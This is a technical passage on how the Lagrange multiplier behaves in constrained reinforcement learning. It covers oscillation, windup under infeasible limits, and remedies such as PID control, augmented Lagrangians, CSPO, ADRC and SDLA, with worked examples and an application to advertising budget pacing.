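Convergence proofs for constrained actor-critic methods usually assume that the multiplier λ changes more slowly than the other variables. The policy can then come close to its best response while λ hardly moves, as in the top row of the table above. Baelde compared this assumption with the default settings, as of August 2026, in OmniSafe, SafePO and Safety Starter Agents (the code OpenAI released with Safety Gym).

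| Library | Policy step size | Multiplier step size | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Starter Agents | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 167 |
| OmniSafe | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |
| SafePO | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |

In all three, the multiplier's step size is more than a hundred times the policy's. Baelde explains that in practice a slow multiplier leaves the constraint violated for a long time, and Stooke and colleagues make the same objection to the slow multipliers in the proofs. After the limit tightens in the running example, the positive violation is 16.2 with r = 4 and 200 with r = 0.1. The theory does not strictly require a slow multiplier. Baelde notes that Vivek Borkar, whose 2005 proof uses one, remarked that the speeds of the policy and the multiplier could be swapped.

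The ratios in the table are upper bounds because the libraries update the multiplier once per batch of experience but take many policy gradient steps on the same batch. With 40 policy steps per batch, for example, the effective ratio in OmniSafe would be about 3. That is still above the threshold of 0.25 in the running example, but the threshold depends on the units of reward and cost. If a designer counted hazard steps in tens instead of ones, c would be ten times smaller and the threshold a hundred times higher. Baelde's comparison assumes that a and c are of similar size. If an implementation uses Adam for both variables, the two learning rates set approximate step lengths instead of multiplying the gradients, so their ratio is not quite the r of the oscillator.

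Other implementation details make oscillation more likely. SafePO, like Stooke and colleagues, divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. Near the resting point, this has the same effect as dividing the policy step size by 1 + λ*. At λ* = 0.7, an r of 4 becomes 6.8 and the friction falls by 41%. Tighter limits have larger optimal multipliers, so the division weakens the friction more.

Delayed measurements also reduce the friction. Baelde trained a deep reinforcement learning agent on a one-step problem with the same reward as the running example and a limit of 0.3. The agent used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, with plain gradient steps for the policy and a multiplier update based on the average cost of the last ten steps. The step sizes had a nominal ratio of 33, but the agent's measured response matched a loop with r = 58. Averaging over ten steps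 instead of using only the latest cut the damping ratio, which compares friction with frequency, from 0.063 to 0.034. As a result, each swing is about 81% as large as the one a cycle earlier, rather than about 67%. Averaging makes the measured cost less noisy, but it also makes λ respond to the policy from a few steps ago.

One published result does not fit the oscillator model. Stooke and colleagues varied the dual step size over several orders of magnitude in a task where the four-legged robot walks to a goal under a cost limit of 50. As the step size grew, the cost oscillated faster, as the theory predicts, but the oscillations also shrank and eventually disappeared. In the running example, a larger step size makes the oscillations larger. After tightening, the cost drops 0.03 below the new limit with α = 0.01, 0.09 with α = 0.04 and 0.11 with α = 0.08.

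Baelde calls the conflict unresolved and suggests an explanation. In the robot's training, the disturbance comes from the policy's own improvement, which has a limited range of speeds. A large enough α would move the loop's natural frequency out of that range. If this is right, the oscillations should first grow and then shrink as α increases, but Baelde has not tested this. The linear equations may also stop applying. Stooke and colleagues found that, with a dual step size of 0.1 in the button task, the penalty jumped between its extremes from one update to the next. The cost no longer oscillated, but the agent earned less reward. In deep reinforcement learning, then, the oscillator model is more useful for explaining why a slow swing occurs than for predicting its size.

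### Starting from a multiplier of zero

After a long period under a loose limit, λ is zero and the agent behaves as if there were no constraint. In the running example, it moves at a speed of 1 under a limit of 1.2. If the limit then drops to 0.5, λ has to grow from zero while the cost is 0.5 above the limit. The cost again takes 94 updates to come down, and λ peaks at 1.12 against a target of 0.5. The positive violation is about 40.6, two and a half times as large as for the change from 0.5 to 0.3.

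The length of the loose period makes no difference to the plain update, because projection keeps λ at zero and the update carries over nothing else. Adam updates λ using a running average of past gradients, which typically keeps 90% of its old value at each update. During the loose period, this average comes to point towards a lower λ, and OmniSafe resets negative values of λ without changing the average. When the limit drops from 1.2 to 0.5, λ therefore stays at zero for three updates and begins to rise on the fourth. A smaller violation takes longer to reverse the average. If the limit drops to 0.98 instead, the cost is only 0.02 too high, and λ does not begin to rise until update 23.

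The OmniSafe guide *Lagrangian Methods* lists overshoot as a known problem. It also warns that a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, while a small one can lead to violations. Tightening a limit that has been loose for a long time also risks violations, even if the initial multiplier was well chosen, because λ has since fallen to zero.

### Windup under a limit that the agent cannot meet

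An infeasible limit causes the opposite problem. Suppose the limit is 0, so the agent is stationary, with λ = 1, and an operator then mistakenly sets the limit to −0.1. The speed cannot go below zero, so the violation stays at 0.1 and each update adds 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004 to λ. After 1,000 updates, λ has risen from 1 to 5. The larger penalty does not change the agent's behavior, because the agent had already stopped.

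If the operator now corrects the limit to 0.3, the agent doesn't move at first. Its cost is 0.3 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.012 per update and takes about 333 updates to get back to 1. Until then, the agent earns a reward return of zero, when the limit would allow 0.255. The speed starts to rise only when λ drops below 1. The cost then overshoots the limit as usual, peaking at about 0.43 about 496 updates after the correction, and the positive violation comes to about 16.9.

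The sample configuration in the OmniSafe guide trains for 10 million steps with 20,000 steps per epoch. With one multiplier update per epoch, the run has 500 updates, so a delay of 333 updates would take up two-thirds of it. Adam can make the windup worse. At SafePO's learning rate of 0.035, a steady violation lasting 1,000 updates adds about 35 to λ, regardless of the violation's size. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ then gives the reward a weight of less than 3%.

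Platt and Barr describe the same problem with two contradictory constraints, one requiring x = 0 and the other x = 1. Their method settles on a compromise for x while the multipliers grow without bound in opposite directions. They suggest capping the multipliers at some large value. OmniSafe has an optional cap, which is off by default. In the running example, a cap of 1 would remove the 333-update wait and still allow every feasible limit. In a real task, the designer doesn't know the largest multiplier that a future limit will need, and a cap below that value makes the violation permanent. In the running example, with a cap of 0.6 and a limit of 0.3, the agent would settle at a cost of 0.4. PID control and other changes to the multiplier update can reduce the swings and the windup without relying on a well-chosen cap alone.

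## PID control and other changes to the multiplier update

The standard update changes λ only by adding up violations, so λ lags behind the cost and overshoots. Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current violation and one proportional to the rate at which cost is rising. This makes the update a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which engineers commonly use to hold a quantity such as temperature at a chosen value.

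### The PID update line by line

The user chooses three non-negative gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. The algorithm starts with an integral I of zero and a stored previous cost of zero, and then repeats these steps once per iteration:

1. Receive the measured cost return J_C.
2. Compute the violation v = J_C − d.
3. Compute the rise in cost u = max(0, J_C − previous J_C).
4. Replace I by max(0, I + v).
5. Set λ = max(0, K_P v + K_I I + K_D u).
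6. Store J_C as the previous cost and pass λ to the policy update.

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the standard update, and K_I is the dual step size α.

Once training has settled, v and u are both zero, so the whole multiplier comes from the integral term. A proportional term alone produces a penalty only while the constraint is violated. In the running example with K_P = 3, no integral term and a limit of 0.3, the cost would stay at 0.475.

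The projection in step 3 makes the derivative term one-sided, so it opposes increases in cost but does not slow decreases. The projection in step 4 keeps the integral I from becoming negative during a long safe period, because a negative integral would delay the response to a later violation. The integral has no upper bound, so windup is still possible under an infeasible limit. The projection in step 5 is the usual projection of λ.

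### How each term responds to a new limit

Suppose a robot averages 25 hazard steps under a limit of 25, and the limit drops to 15. The violation v jumps from 0 to 10, and the proportional term adds 10K_P to λ in the same iteration. The integral also grows by 10 and keeps growing until the cost reaches 15. The derivative term stays at zero because it compares two measured costs, neither of which depends on d. If the limit instead rises to 35, the proportional term subtracts 10K_P at once, and the derivative term responds only when the robot's cost starts to rise.

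*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the PID rule with the derivative of the violation instead of the cost. The two versions agree while d is constant, apart from the one-sided projection. But if d drops by 10 between two iterations and the robot's behavior stays the same, the violation still rises by 10, and λ jumps by an additional 10K_D for one iteration. Restarting the controller when the limit changes has a similar effect, because it resets the stored cost to zero and the next iteration counts the entire cost as a rise. Restarting also erases the integral.

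In practice, the proportional response may be less abrupt than in the pseudocode. Stooke and colleagues smooth both new terms because their cost estimates are noisy. Their running averages keep 95% of the old value for the proportional term and 90% for the derivative term, which measures the rise in cost over 15 iterations. If an implementation smooths v with the 95% average, 5% of the jump reaches λ in the first iteration and half of it within about 14 iterations.

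### The running example with a proportional gain of 3

In the oscillator model, the proportional term adds friction. With x again the distance of the policy parameter above its new resting value, the equation of motion becomes

d²x/dt² + η(a + K_P c²)(dx/dt) + ηαc²x = 0.

The spring strength is unchanged, but the friction rises from ηa to η(a + K_P c²), so the policy now oscillates only if α/η exceeds (a + K_P c²)²/(4c²). Stooke and colleagues show that with many policy parameters, the added friction acts along the gradient of the cost and cannot reduce the damping in any direction.

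The running example has a = c = 1, η = 0.01 and α = 0.04. A gain of 3 raises the threshold from 0.25 to 4, which is exactly the ratio of the two step sizes, so the repeated swings disappear. After the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the cost follows

θ(t) = 0.3 + (0.2 − 0.002t)e^(−0.02t).

The multiplier jumps from 0.5 to 1.1 and then declines towards 0.7. The cost falls by 0.053 in the first 10 updates, compared with 0.004 under the standard method. It first meets the new limit at update 100, slightly later than under the standard method (update 94), but is much closer to the limit for most of that time. At update 50, the cost is 0.037 above the limit, compared with 0.121 under the standard method. It then drops only to 0.295, rather than 0.211.

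When the limit rises from 0.3 to 0.5, λ drops immediately from 0.7 to 0.1 and then climbs to 0.5. The cost peaks at 0.505 instead of 0.589. The positive violation is about 5.7 instead of 16.2 when the limit is tightened, and about 0.7 instead of 11.2 when it is relaxed. All figures for this section's example assume continuous time and exact cost measurements.

The signed violation is still 5 for tightening and −5 for relaxing. The proportional term is zero at both resting points, so the integral must still supply the whole change in λ, which it can do only by accumulating violation. Therefore, no K_P can reduce the positive violation for tightening below 5. A gain of 30 reaches this minimum. The cost falls to about 0.006 above the limit within 20 updates, but the remaining excess then takes more than 500 updates to halve.

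A large proportional gain also passes measurement noise on to the policy. If a batch overestimates the cost by 0.05, a proportional gain of 3 raises λ by 0.15, while the integral term raises it by 0.002.

The proportional term helps most when λ has fallen to zero under a loose limit. If the limit then drops from 1.2 to 0.5, the term immediately raises λ to 1.5, and the positive violation is about 14.2, compared with 40.6 without it.

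### Setting the integral to the new multiplier

An operator who knows the optimal multiplier for the new limit, perhaps from earlier training runs, can set the integral term to that value when the limit changes. The integral term then needs no net change, so the total signed violation is zero. Some positive violation remains because the policy takes time to adjust to the new limit.

| Update rule | Positive violation, 0.5 → 0.3 | Positive violation, 0.3 → 0.5 |
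|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.2 | 11.2 |
| Standard, with preset integral | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Proportional gain of 3 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Proportional gain of 3, with preset integral | 3.7 | 3.7 |

When the limit tightens, presetting the integral helps less than adding a proportional term. Without that term, a preset λ starts at its correct value of 0.7, but the cost takes 68 updates to fall to the limit. During those updates λ keeps rising, and the usual swings follow.

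When the limit is relaxed, presetting the integral increases the violation. The standard update starts with a penalty that is too high for the new limit, which holds the agent back at first. Presetting removes this excess, so the agent speeds up sooner and overshoots further. An operator who cares more about violations than about lost reward would preset the integral only when tightening the limit.

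The benefit also depends on how well the operator knows λ*. Setting the integral term to 0.6 instead of 0.7 leaves a signed violation of 0.1/0.04 = 2.5. In deep reinforcement learning, the right value may be harder to find than in this example because it changes with the reward scale and any rescaling of the gradients.

### Why the derivative term is harder to predict

In the running example, the derivative term slows the rise in cost after the limit is relaxed but makes the overshoot worse. With K_D = 100 and no proportional term, the cost peaks at 0.614 at update 226 after the limit is relaxed from 0.3 to 0.5. Under the standard update, it peaks at 0.589 at update 162. The overshoot is larger with the derivative term because the cost spends longer below the limit, which gives the integral more time to shrink.

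This agrees with the derivation by Stooke and colleagues, in which the derivative term weakens both the friction and the pull towards the limit. The term also adds a force that depends on the curvature of the cost, but this force is zero in the running example because the cost is linear. They warn that the derivative method may be prone to instability.

Their experiments were more favourable to derivative control. In the four-legged robot's button task, with a limit of 200, it removed the overshoot seen with both the standard update and the proportional-integral version. It also reduced overshoot in the two tasks where they raised the limit after 5 million steps. The results probably differ because neural network training has delays that the one-parameter model leaves out. For example, an optimiser with momentum keeps moving the policy in its old direction after λ changes. A derivative term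 can help stabilise a system with such delays.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues combined the controller with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. In each iteration, they collected 13,312 environment steps, updated λ once and trained the policy with eight passes over the batch. They tuned the gains by hand.

The first experiment compared the standard update with a proportional-integral controller in the four-legged button task, under limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With K_I = 0.01, the standard update made both cost and return oscillate. Adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits, which suggests that an operator could change the limit within this range without retuning the gains. However, each limit had its own training run, so the results do not show how the controller responds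 when the limit changes.

A second set of experiments varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1. In the same robot's goal task, with a limit of 50, proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise when K_I was above 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues plotted the final return against the positive violation summed over training, averaging four runs per setting. The proportional-integral controller reached combinations of high return and low violation that the standard update did not reach at any K_I. It also lowered the positive violation in three other tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Four runs per setting are few, but the improvement appeared in all four tasks and over a wide range of gains.

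The standard update can also suppress the oscillations if K_I is high enough, but this lowers reward, as it did with K_I = 0.1 in the button task described earlier. In the same task, a proportional-integral controller with K_I = 0.001 damped most of the oscillations while keeping the penalty fairly steady, and it achieved a higher return. Each run lasted 40 million steps.

The optimal multiplier scales with the reward, so the gains must too. If all rewards become ten times larger and the gains stay the same, λ jumps by only a tenth of what it should when the limit changes. To avoid retuning, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. They tested this on a simple point robot under a limit of 25, multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three reward scales produced nearly identical learning curves with the rescaling and very different ones without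 it.

In the main experiments, the limit stayed fixed within each run. The only direct evidence on a changed limit comes from two tasks in which it was raised, in runs designed to show the derivative term. The large reduction in violation that the running example predicts for tightening is therefore still untested for neural network policies.

### Quadratic penalties and CSPO

An augmented Lagrangian also adds damping. It subtracts a quadratic penalty, ½K(J_C − d)², from the policy's objective in addition to the usual λ(J_C − d). The penalty's gradient is K(J_C − d) times the gradient of the cost, so the total weight on cost becomes λ + K(J_C − d). With K = 3, the running example behaves exactly as it does with a proportional gain of 3.

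The method of Stooke and colleagues and the penalty method are identical in continuous time. Stooke and colleagues argue that the penalty method adds a further term to the damping, which involves the curvature of the cost and may reduce the friction, and that their method avoids this. But their own damping formula contains λ times the curvature of the cost, and their λ includes the proportional term, so the difference is mostly one of notation. The methods can differ in practice, because a penalty inside the objective can change with the estimated cost after every gradient step, while a proportional term stays constant until the next multiplier update.

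Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use a penalty that acts only during a violation and adapts to the slope of the cost. Their effective multiplier is

λ + κ max(0, J_C − d)/‖∇J_C‖²,

where κ is a recovery factor between 0 and 1 and ‖∇J_C‖ is the length of the cost gradient. (They also add a small constant to the denominator.) Where a small change in the policy would change the cost a lot, the correction is weaker, which reduces the risk of overshooting. Where the cost responds weakly, the correction is stronger. The extra term vanishes when the limit is satisfied, so the method keeps the same candidate solutions as the original problem.

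In the running example, the gradient has length 1, so κ acts as a proportional gain that cannot exceed 1 and switches off when the cost is below the limit. With κ = 0.85, the positive violation is about 11.0 for tightening from 0.5 to 0.3 and 8.2 for relaxing. Both values lie between those of the standard update and a proportional gain of 3. The correction starts immediately when the limit tightens, but after a relaxation it starts only once the cost exceeds the new limit.

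Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and a limit of 25. The table gives the average final return for some of the tasks, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | Standard update | PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 21.78 (22.0) | 6.36 (25.1) | 23.79 (23.7) |
| Car robot, goal | 27.70 (26.8) | 6.23 (24.6) | 27.11 (24.0) |
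| Point robot, buttons | 9.05 (24.1) | 1.39 (24.0) | 10.15 (24.4) |
| Hopper, velocity | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| HalfCheetah, velocity | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |

PID control did well in the two velocity tasks and very badly in the three navigation tasks. Its cost in navigation was about the same as that of the other methods, so excessive caution does not explain its low returns. Stooke and colleagues, by contrast, kept high returns in similar tasks. They tuned their gains by hand, so poorly suited gains could explain the difference, but a comparison of final results cannot confirm that.

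Belouadah and colleagues also measure the time to safety, the number of training epochs between the start of a violation and the return to the limit. CSPO is designed to recover more slowly where the cost gradient is large, and for the Ant robot it took an average of 5.25 epochs there, compared with 3.63 where the gradient was small. Time to safety would suit an experiment in which the limit tightens during training, but these violations arose under a constant limit. The researchers also trained the point robot under several limits, each in a separate run.

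The recovery factor κ needs tuning. The main experiments use 0.85 for velocity tasks and 0.3 for navigation. An alternative sets κ to the violation divided by the limit, capped at 1. If the limit fell from 25 to 15 while the cost stayed at 25, κ would become 0.67 and then shrink as the cost fell toward the limit.

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor et al., first released in October 2025) also keeps the limit fixed within each run. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the augmented Lagrangian approach to problems with a separate multiplier for each state.

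### Active disturbance rejection control

A sudden change in the target can cause overshoot, so a controller can move the target gradually instead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues do this with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from control engineering that estimates unknown influences on a system and compensates for them. They model the second derivative of the cost as the multiplier's effect plus a disturbance, which covers everything else that happens during training. An observer estimates the disturbance from the measured costs.

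The controller steers the cost towards a reference r(t) that starts at the current cost and approaches d smoothly. If the cost is initially constant and exceeds the limit by D, the reference is

r(t) = d + D(1 + kt)e^(−kt),

where k sets the speed. The multiplier then responds to the difference between the cost and r(t), instead of the difference between the cost and d.

Substituting the observer's equations into the controller gives a rule with proportional, integral and derivative terms, plus a correction for the acceleration of the reference r. If r is constant at d, this is an ordinary PID rule with different tuning parameters, so the main addition to PID is the gradual reference.

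Zhang, Zhang and colleagues derive the method for a constant d and use the reference to soften the start of training. An operator could also restart the reference whenever the limit changes. After a relaxation, the target would rise gradually towards the new limit, and a cost that followed it would never exceed that limit. After a tightening, the target would stay above the new limit while it fell, so a cost that followed it exactly would violate the constraint. The positive violation would be 2D/k. In the running example, with D = 0.2 and k = 0.04, that is 10, compared with 5.7 for an immediate change with a proportional gain of 3. A gradual reference therefore suits relaxations better, unless a sudden jump in λ would destabilise the policy.

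On tasks from OmniSafe, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report up to 74% fewer violations, up to 89% smaller violations and up to 67% lower average costs, with competitive rewards. A lower average cost is not always an improvement, since a cost far below the limit can mean that the agent could have earned more reward while staying within it.

They prove that their disturbance estimate has a smaller error than pure integral control's at every frequency if the observer's gain is above a lower bound. They present this bound as a replacement for trial-and-error tuning, but it depends on how strongly the disturbance can vary with the cost and its rate of change, which a designer would not normally know before training. The theorem also compares ADRC with the standard update, not with a well-tuned PID controller.

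### Remedies for windup

PID control reduces the damage from an infeasible limit but does not prevent it. In the earlier example, an operator sets the limit to −0.1 for 1,000 updates, which raises the integral term from 1 to 5, and then corrects the limit to 0.3. With a proportional gain of 3, the agent stays still for 258 updates after the correction instead of 333, because the proportional term subtracts 0.9 from λ. The wait is still long because the integral term has to shrink first. The cost then approaches the limit from below without overshooting.

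*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) prevents large multipliers from producing very large policy updates. Each constraint has a non-negative parameter z, and a softmax function converts these parameters into positive weights. The weights on the constraints and the reward always add up to 1.

One experiment tested normalised multipliers by changing a constraint during training. An agent in a video-game arena had to navigate to a goal without touching the ground, which was impossible. After 7.5 million steps, a feasible constraint replaced this one for the final 2.5 million. With ordinary multipliers, the weight on the constraint grew without bound, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. With normalised multipliers, both the weight and the error stayed bounded. This is direct evidence that an infeasible constraint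 can do lasting damage, although the change was much more extreme than a modest shift in the limit.

Normalisation bounds the weights but not z. In the running example, let the ratio of the cost weight to the reward weight replace λ, starting at 1. If z follows the standard update, the 1,000 infeasible updates raise z by 4 and the ratio to about 55. After the correction, z still takes about 333 updates to return to its earlier value. Normalisation protects the learning process but does not by itself shorten this recovery time. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do, bounds the weights in the same way.

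When there are many constraints with bounded weights and several remain violated, those constraints take almost all of the weight and the agent stops learning its main task. When Roy and colleagues used five constraints, the agent satisfied them but did not solve the navigation task. It succeeded after they added a constraint requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and results were best when they also applied that constraint's weight to the reward.

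A different remedy is to let the integral forget old violations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, replace the sum in step 4 of the PID algorithm with a weighted average:

I ← I + w(v − I), with w between 0 and 1.

The average can never exceed the largest past violation, so there is no windup. In the running example, the integral term, I, would settle at 0.1 under the infeasible limit. With w = 0.05, it would reach zero about six updates after the limit is corrected.

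An integral that does not retain past violations cannot keep the multiplier positive after the violation ends. In the running example, with a limit of 0.3 and gains K_P and K_I that add up to 10, the cost would settle 0.064 above the limit. The paper's pseudocode has a different problem: it replaces v − I with its positive part, so the integral I never decreases and the penalty from a temporary violation is permanent.

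Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested the method on a car robot with a fixed limit of 25. Proportional control alone earned little reward, and PID control often violated the limit and gave erratic returns. The weighted average stayed within the limit and performed well. Their agent also chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost from a set of candidates, which may have helped keep the cost under the limit even with a small multiplier.

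The remaining option is a cap on λ, and a known safe policy can show how high it needs to be. Suppose a policy has a reward return of R_s and a cost return that is σ below the limit. At the optimal multiplier, its Lagrangian R_s + λ*σ cannot exceed the best reward return V*(d), so

λ*(d) ≤ (V*(d) − R_s)/σ.

A designer who does not know V*(d) can replace it with any upper bound on the reward return. In the running example, standing still has a reward and cost of zero, and no policy has a reward return above 0.5. For a limit of 0.3, a cap of 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 is therefore high enough, although the optimal multiplier is only 0.7. For a limit of 0.1, the cap rises to 5. The designer should calculate the cap for the tightest limit that the agent may later have to meet. If that limit is close to the lowest achievable cost, the cap becomes too large to prevent much windup.

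### Solving for the multiplier afresh

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) removes the accumulated integral. Its method, SDLA, computes a new λ from each batch of episodes. This would not work with the ordinary Lagrangian, because for a fixed policy the best λ is zero if the cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed value if it is above.

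SDLA therefore minimises a different function of λ. Away from the bounds at zero and λ_max, the solution satisfies

λ = β(J_C + m(λ) − d).

Here m(λ) is a second average of the batch's costs, weighted toward episodes with a high reward after the penalty, and β sets how strong the response is. A search over λ finds the solution in 15 steps, so the method needs no dual step size.

The penalty switches on when J_C and m(0) add up to more than d, which can happen while the agent is still within the limit. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 15 and a weighted average of 12, λ is positive because the sum is 27. When the limit changes, λ changes with the next batch. An infeasible limit leaves no windup in λ, although the policy may still need time to recover.

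The weakness is that β has to match the limit. Yu and colleagues prove that SDLA reaches the exact optimum of an entropy-regularised problem if β equals the optimal multiplier divided by the weighted cost at the optimum, and if the policy and the multiplier do not react too strongly to each other. The optimal multiplier and the weighted cost at the optimum generally depend on d. In the running example, every episode under a given policy has the same cost, so m = θ and the matching value is β = (1 − d)/d, which is 1 for a limit of 0.5 and 2.33 for a limit of 0.3.

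If β stays at 1 when the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the agent settles at a cost of 0.433, permanently above the limit. If β is 2.33 and the limit rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the cost settles at 0.382, which is safe but gives up reward. The standard update would eventually reach the right cost in both cases. Yu and colleagues bound the violation that a mismatched β can cause. When the cap on λ is high enough, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/β, but a larger β weakens their guarantee on reward.

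The experiments include HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act from first-person images. The limit is 5 in three of its environments and 50 in the others. SDLA with PPO had a higher average reward than a human baseline in six of eighteen settings while keeping the average cost within the limit. Each environment's limit is fixed, so the experiments do not test whether one β works for an agent whose limit changes.

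## Tracking a limit that keeps moving

After a single change in the limit, the multiplier eventually settles. If the limit keeps changing, the multiplier has to keep adjusting, and how well it tracks the limit depends on how fast the limit moves compared with the natural frequency of the policy and multiplier updates. Budget pacing in online advertising is a common example.

### Pacing an advertising budget

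An advertiser sets a daily budget, and software bids for the advertiser in a separate auction each time a suitable user loads a page. Budget pacing spreads the spending over the day so that the money does not run out too early. The major internet advertising platforms have offered budget pacing since they started, according to *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2024).

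In CMDP terms, the reward is the value of the advertisements shown, the cost is the money spent and the limit is the planned rate of spending. *Analysis of Dual-Based PID Controllers through Convolutional Mirror Descent* (Balseiro, Lu and colleagues, 2022) notes that if auction values and competition stayed the same all day, the target for average spending should be the same in each auction.

Traffic varies over the day, and advertisers may want their spending to follow it, as Apparaju, Niu and Qi (2025) note in *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing*. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) divides the day into 96 intervals of 15 minutes and gives each a share of the budget proportional to its expected number of ad requests. With a budget of $960, an even plan would allow $10 per interval. Under Chen's plan, an interval with 2% of the day's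 expected requests gets $19.20, and one with 0.2% gets $1.92.

A controller then compares actual spending with the plan, for example once a minute. If spending is ahead of the plan, the controller raises the multiplier, which lowers the bids. When the budget is the only constraint, Chen's formula sets the bid for a click to the click's value divided by λ.

Pacing engineers often apply a controller to the change in the multiplier rather than to the multiplier itself. Balseiro and colleagues therefore call the standard update a proportional controller, while Stooke and colleagues call it integral control.

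Chen describes several practical difficulties. If the advertiser pays per click, spending is recorded only after users click. A controller that doesn't account for this delay treats the missing payments as underspending and keeps raising the bid, which can cause oscillation or overspending. The effect of a bid also depends on the competition. A small increase may not change spending while the bid is below most rival bids, but may raise it sharply once the bid passes a cluster of them. A controller with fixed gains can therefore work in one market and oscillate in another. If the spending plan is based on a wrong traffic forecast, tracking the plan perfectly does not correct it.

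### A local model of the moving optimum

Baelde, the preprint's only author, works at the advertising company Antvoice and developed the local model with λ* = ab/c² for this application. Baelde tested the preprint's claims in simulations, not on auction data.

The model describes small movements around an optimum where the constraint is active. Near this point, the reward is a quadratic function of the policy and the cost is linear. The multiplier stays positive, so projection has no effect. The environment changes slowly enough that conditions are nearly constant within an episode.

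The formulas also represent the whole policy by a single number θ. For a policy with many parameters, this simplification is exact only if cost rises fastest along a principal direction of the curvature. Baelde does not bound the error in other cases, so the formulas are only a guide for neural networks.

In this model, a changing environment can move the limit or change c, the rate at which cost rises with θ. A moving limit produces an oscillation of bounded size, whereas a changing c can make an oscillation grow.

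### A limit that oscillates

Suppose the limit rises and falls by A around its average. The excess b that the constraint has to remove then also varies by A in each direction, so the optimal multiplier swings by

2Aa/c²

from its lowest to its highest value. An agent that follows a slow cycle needs at least this swing in λ, whatever its step sizes. With a = c = 1 and A = 0.1, Baelde found a swing of 0.2 for very slow cycles at every combination tested, with dual step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.1 and policy step sizes from 0.001 to 0.5. The multiplier can swing less under a fast cycle, but only because the agent fails to follow the limit.

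The policy's response keeps this swing in λ finite. If the policy stayed fixed, λ would accumulate violation through each half-cycle, and its swing would grow without bound as the cycle slowed.

The swing is largest when the limit oscillates near the natural frequency of the two updates, which is about c√(ηα) radians per update. For r above a²/c², Baelde shows that the worst swing is approximately

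(2Aa/c²) × (rc²/a²),

so it grows in proportion to the ratio of the step sizes. In the numerical check, the worst swings were 0.29, 2.1 and 22.3 for ratios of 1, 10 and 100, compared with the minimum of 0.2. These figures come from the linear model, which lets λ become negative. The average multiplier was 1, so projection would cut off most of the largest swing.

In the running example, let η = 0.01 and α = 0.04, and let the limit oscillate between 0.3 and 0.5. The optimal multiplier then moves between 0.7 and 0.5. The natural period is 314 updates. The table shows the steady oscillation after the initial transient, assuming continuous time and exact cost measurements. The tracking error is the largest difference between the cost and the limit at the same moment.

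| Period of the limit, in updates | Cost | λ | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31,416 | 0.4 ± 0.100 | 0.6 ± 0.100 | 0.0005 |
| 3,142 | 0.4 ± 0.101 | 0.6 ± 0.103 | 0.005 |
| 628 | 0.4 ± 0.126 | 0.6 ± 0.179 | 0.045 |
| 314 | 0.4 ± 0.200 | 0.6 ± 0.447 | 0.224 |
| 157 | 0.4 ± 0.032 | 0.6 ± 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 31 | 0.4 ± 0.001 | 0.6 ± 0.020 | 0.101 |

At a period of 3,142, the agent follows the limit closely, about 25 updates late. The standard update can't remove the remaining error, because it changes λ only while there is a violation. The optimal multiplier changes by at most 0.0002 per update, and a violation of 0.005 is just enough to move λ that fast, since 0.04 × 0.005 = 0.0002. In general, the error under a slow cycle is Aωa/(αc²), where ω is the frequency of the limit in radians per update, so doubling either the dual step size or the period halves the error.

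At a period of 314, the cost swings twice as far as the limit and lags it by a quarter of a cycle, so the cost is at its peak of 0.6 when the limit falls through 0.4. The tracking error of 0.224 is more than twice the limit's movement of 0.1, so an agent that ignored the limit and kept its speed at 0.4 would stay closer to it. The positive violation is about 22 per cycle, compared with 5 at the slower period. Because the faster cycle repeats ten times as often, it causes more than forty times as much violation over the same number of updates.

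When the limit moves much faster than the natural frequency, the policy barely reacts. The cost stays near the average limit, so the error is about as large as the limit's movement.

### Choosing an update for a known cycle

A designer who expects a cyclical limit might slow the multiplier so that it averages over the cycle. In the running example, this helps when the cycle's period is 314 but is much worse when it is 3,142. The next table compares it with other changes to the update.

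| Change | Error at period 3,142 | Error at period 314 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| α reduced to 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.102 |
| η raised to 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.062 |
| Proportional gain of 3 | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| λ also moves with λ* | 0.001 | 0.200 |

Reducing α to 0.001 makes the multiplier too slow to follow either cycle. The average cost is still 0.4, but the agent exceeds the limit by about 0.1 once per cycle. A faster policy or a proportional term adds damping, which reduces the error where the standard update resonates but barely changes the slow case.

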